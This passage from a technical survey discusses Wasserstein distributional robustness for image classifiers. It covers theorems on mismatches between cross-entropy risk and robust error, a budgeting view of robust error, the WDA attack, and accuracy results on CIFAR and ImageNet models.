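With only two classes, a correct prediction always has a lower cross-entropy than a wrong one, so a reversal requires at least two different predictions. In their second theorem, which covers this case, Le and colleagues construct a data set and two classifiers for any budget. The first classifier has a robust error as close to 100% as desired and the second has a robust error of zero, but the first has the lower Wasserstein risk.

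At $p=\infty$, the data set has 99% of its weight at a point 0 on a line and 1% at $3\varepsilon$. The first classifier gives the true class a probability of 0.999 everywhere except at the point $\varepsilon$, where it gives 0.4999. The adversary can move the weight at 0 to that point, but the weight at $3\varepsilon$ is too far away. The robust error is 99%, and the risk is

$$0.99\times 0.6934+0.01\times 0.001\approx 0.686.$$

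The second classifier gives the true class 0.501 everywhere. It is never wrong, but its risk is 0.691.

For finite $p$, a single data point is enough to show that Wasserstein risk and robust error can differ. Le and colleagues place the misclassified input slightly farther away than $\varepsilon$, so the budget can move 99% of the weight there but not all of it.

The theorem requires some correct predictions to have a lower loss than every wrong prediction, and others to have a loss that reaches or exceeds the lowest loss of any wrong prediction, at least in the limit. Cross-entropy, the margin loss, the hinge loss and the logits ratio used in AutoAttack all meet this condition. ReDLR, Bai and colleagues' rectified version of that ratio, also meets it, because its loss is zero for wrong predictions and approaches zero for barely correct ones.

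### What the theorems imply for training

Because the theorems cover $p=\infty$, they apply to both PGD training and distributional methods, and are no reason to prefer one over the other. The first theorem also shows that the same losses preserve the ranking when there is no adversary. The mismatch is therefore a general property of surrogate losses that also applies to Wasserstein robustness.

The theorems concern rankings over all data sets and all classifiers, including classifiers that no training run would produce, so they do not show that minimising cross-entropy fails in practice. Among the networks that Le and colleagues attacked, an ordinarily trained WideResNet had 0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the best adversarially trained one reached 73.8% against a pointwise adversary.

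A sufficiently low risk guarantees a low robust error. A wrong prediction gives the true class a probability of at most one half, so its cross-entropy is at least $\log 2\approx 0.69$. The robust error is therefore at most the Wasserstein risk divided by 0.69. A risk of 0.07 limits the error to about 10%, but a risk above 0.69 gives no guarantee. The theorems matter most above 0.69, where two imperfect models may differ in confidence as well as accuracy.

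*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (2023) makes a related argument about the attack on a single model. Cross-entropy is an upper bound on the error, up to scaling, and raising an upper bound need not raise the error. Suppose a ball contains one point where the true class has probability 0.15 and each of nine other classes has about 0.094, and another point where the true class has 0.45 and one other class has 0.55. A cross-entropy attack selects the first point, which the model classifies correctly, and misses the second, which it misclassifies. Training on such points does not guarantee an improvement in robustness.

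*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats the argument and adds that robust overfitting should therefore be no surprise. This explanation is weak because a misaligned loss would be misaligned on both training and test images, which does not explain why robust accuracy diverges between them.

### Disagreement between trained models

Le and colleagues also looked for reversals among trained CIFAR-10 networks. They compared a ResNet-18 by Sehwag and colleagues with eight other models, maximising the error and the cross-entropy separately over the same sets of perturbed images. On the full test set, one of the eight had both higher robust accuracy and higher cross-entropy risk than the ResNet-18 at $p=1$, 2 and $\infty$.

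A more extreme comparison used a single unmodified test image for each pair of models. In every pair, the classifier with the lower cross-entropy risk misclassified the image and the other classified it correctly.

The full test set gives more relevant evidence because Le and colleagues selected the single images to produce a reversal. Both comparisons use a finite set of candidate perturbations instead of the whole Wasserstein ball. The search that produced most of these candidates stops soon after it reaches an error, so a stronger cross-entropy attack might find much higher losses. In the single-image comparisons, an error of 0 means only that the model classified every candidate correctly. The experiments show that Wasserstein risk and robust accuracy can rank real networks differently, but not how often this would mislead someone choosing between training methods.

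### Robust error as a budgeting problem

The robust error is easier to analyse than the Wasserstein risk because it depends on each image only through its distance to the nearest misclassified input. Let $d_i$ be that distance for image $i$, with $d_i=0$ if the model already misclassifies it. Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2020), in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, show that for a finite data set with weights $p_i$ and a limit $\varepsilon$ on the average displacement, the robust error is

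$$\max_v\Big\{\sum_i v_i:\;\sum_i d_i v_i\le\varepsilon,\;\;0\le v_i\le p_i\Big\},$$

where $v_i$ is the weight that the adversary moves from image $i$ to an error. The best strategy is greedy. The adversary starts with the images closest to an error and continues until the budget runs out, possibly moving only part of the last image's weight. Replacing $d_i$ with $d_i^p$ and $\varepsilon$ with $\varepsilon^p$ gives the result for other finite orders.

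Suppose four equally weighted images lie at distances 0, 0.5, 1.5 and 4 from the nearest misclassified point, and $\varepsilon=1$. A pointwise adversary succeeds on the first two, so the robust error is 50%. With $p=1$, a Wasserstein adversary can move the images a total distance of 4. Moving the second and third images uses 2, and the remaining 2 is enough to move half of the fourth image's weight, so the error is 87.5%. With $p=2$, the squared distances can total 4, which is enough to move the second and third images and 9% of the fourth's weight, so the error is 77%.

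Ho-Nguyen and Wright also give the condition for keeping the robust error at or below a given level. For a level of 10% at $p=1$, the 10% of images closest to an error must be on average at least $10\varepsilon$ away from one. With $\varepsilon=8/255$, that is 80/255, almost a third of the brightness range. At $p=2$, their root-mean-square distance must be at least $\sqrt{10}\,\varepsilon$, or about 25/255. Very few image classifiers are likely to meet either condition.

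For linear classifiers, Ho-Nguyen and Wright minimise the robust error itself. This is equivalent to minimising a regularised ramp loss, which is flat for confident predictions and sloped in between. The loss is not convex, but standard descent methods appeared to find the global minimum in their experiments. For a small enough budget, the solution has the largest margin among the classifiers with the fewest training errors. With $n$ equally weighted examples, this guarantee requires a budget below $1/n$ of the margin. If the data are separable, a pointwise objective with a small radius is minimised by any classifier whose margin exceeds the radius, so the distributional objective is more selective here.

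### A two-stage distributional attack

Nobody can compute the distances $d_i$ exactly for a deep network. Le and colleagues' Wasserstein distributional attack (WDA) first searches for nearby errors and then solves the budgeting problem.

In the search stage, the attack picks the highest-scoring wrong classes for each correctly classified image, three for CIFAR-10 and five for CIFAR-100. For each of these classes, it moves the image in steps of $\varepsilon/4$, each in the direction that most quickly raises that class's logit relative to the true one. If it finds an error, it bisects the last step eight times to find a point just past the boundary. Otherwise, it stops after 16 steps, a total length of $4\varepsilon$. It keeps the closest error found across these classes.

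In the allocation stage, a linear program chooses how much of each image's weight to keep at the original and how much to move to a misclassified candidate, so as to maximise the total error within the transport budget. At $p=\infty$ the problem can be solved separately for each image, and an image's weight moves if there is a misclassified candidate within $\varepsilon$.

The allocation stage avoids using the attack's budget on images that the model already misclassifies, which is the problem that motivated ReDLR. *Machine Learning Adversarial Attacks using Partial Sinkhorn Optimization* (Bertolace, Gatsis and Margellos, 2026) discourages this with an entropic penalty and reports stronger attacks than one-step FGSM on synthetic data and MNIST. WDA needs no penalty, because moving a misclassified image cannot increase the error count.

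Any attack can supply WDA's candidates, so Le and colleagues could test how much its allocation adds. On Sehwag and colleagues' CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 at $p=2$, accuracy was 46.71% when every image moved to the output of W-PGD, the first-order distributional attack. It fell to 31.42% when WDA used W-PGD to find its candidates, and to 25.19% with WDA's own search. Part of the drop to 31.42% comes from better candidates, since WDA also ran W-PGD at a radius of $4\varepsilon$ and refined the errors by bisection.

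The attack gives only a lower bound on the robust error. If the search missed closer errors, the true robust accuracy would be lower than the attack suggests.

### Accuracy by Wasserstein order

The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of five RobustBench models. The radius, measured by the largest pixel change, is 8/255 for CIFAR and 4/255 for ImageNet. The candidates come from the minimum-margin attack, an existing pointwise method. Each row uses the same candidates, so only the transport constraint changes between the last three columns.

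| Data and network | Clean | Pointwise ($p=\infty$) | $p=2$ | $p=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68 | 73.82 | 50.70 | 33.54 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 84.59 | 56.01 | 32.74 | 17.31 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 73.85 | 39.43 | 14.70 | 1.86 |
| ImageNet, Swin-L | 78.62 | 60.02 | 38.16 | 21.64 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 52.92 | 25.66 | 5.73 | 0.62 |

The CIFAR-100 WideResNet correctly classifies 39% of images under a pointwise attack but fewer than 2% when only the average displacement is limited. At $p=2$, WDA's own search lowers accuracy further on all five models in the table, for example to 42.57% on the CIFAR-10 WideResNet-94-16.

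The low figures at $p=1$ are partly due to the distributional adversary's freedom to change some images by several times the usual radius, and such changes are easier to see. The drops therefore do not mean that the models fail at what they were trained for.

The change of constraint can also alter how models rank. Among six robust CIFAR-10 WideResNets with clean accuracy above 92%, a 2023 model by Xu, Sun and colleagues had the lowest pointwise accuracy, 65.84%, compared with 70.84% for Wang, Pang and colleagues' WideResNet-70-16. But under WDA with its own search, the Xu model scored 40.76% at $p=2$ and 27.69% at $p=1$, against 38.32% and 24.87% for the Wang model. This moved the Xu model from last to second at both orders, while the other five stayed in the same order. Pointwise accuracy is therefore a useful guide to distributional accuracy, but it can't replace measuring it.

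### Testing a method on its own objective

AutoAttack's adversary is pointwise, so AutoAttack scores alone do not test a method that trains against a distributional adversary on its own objective. Most of the training methods above use a distributional adversary, including the coordinated ones with the largest reported gains. Testing only with AutoAttack matters less for UDR-PGD, because its measured CIFAR-10 perturbations stayed within about 10% of the pointwise radius. Even WDA would be an incomplete test for ARMOR, because ARMOR's adversary can also reweight the images.

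Bai, He and colleagues (2025) tested their fine-tuned models against an order-2 adversary, but they used W-PGD, which now looks too weak. At the same order and radius, Le and colleagues' attack lowers the accuracy of the original models by Cui, Tian and colleagues and by Wang, Pang and colleagues to 35.17% and 34.73%. These accuracies are 17 to 18 points below those measured with W-PGD before fine-tuning, whereas fine-tuning raised accuracy under W-PGD by less than five points. The gains may be real, but confirming them would require running the stronger attack on the models before and after fine-tuning.

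A full evaluation would include both the Wasserstein risk under the training loss and the robust error, measured at the order and radius used in training. If the risk falls but the robust error does not, the optimisation has worked and the problem is the surrogate loss. If neither falls on test data, the cause may be a weak training attack or overfitting.
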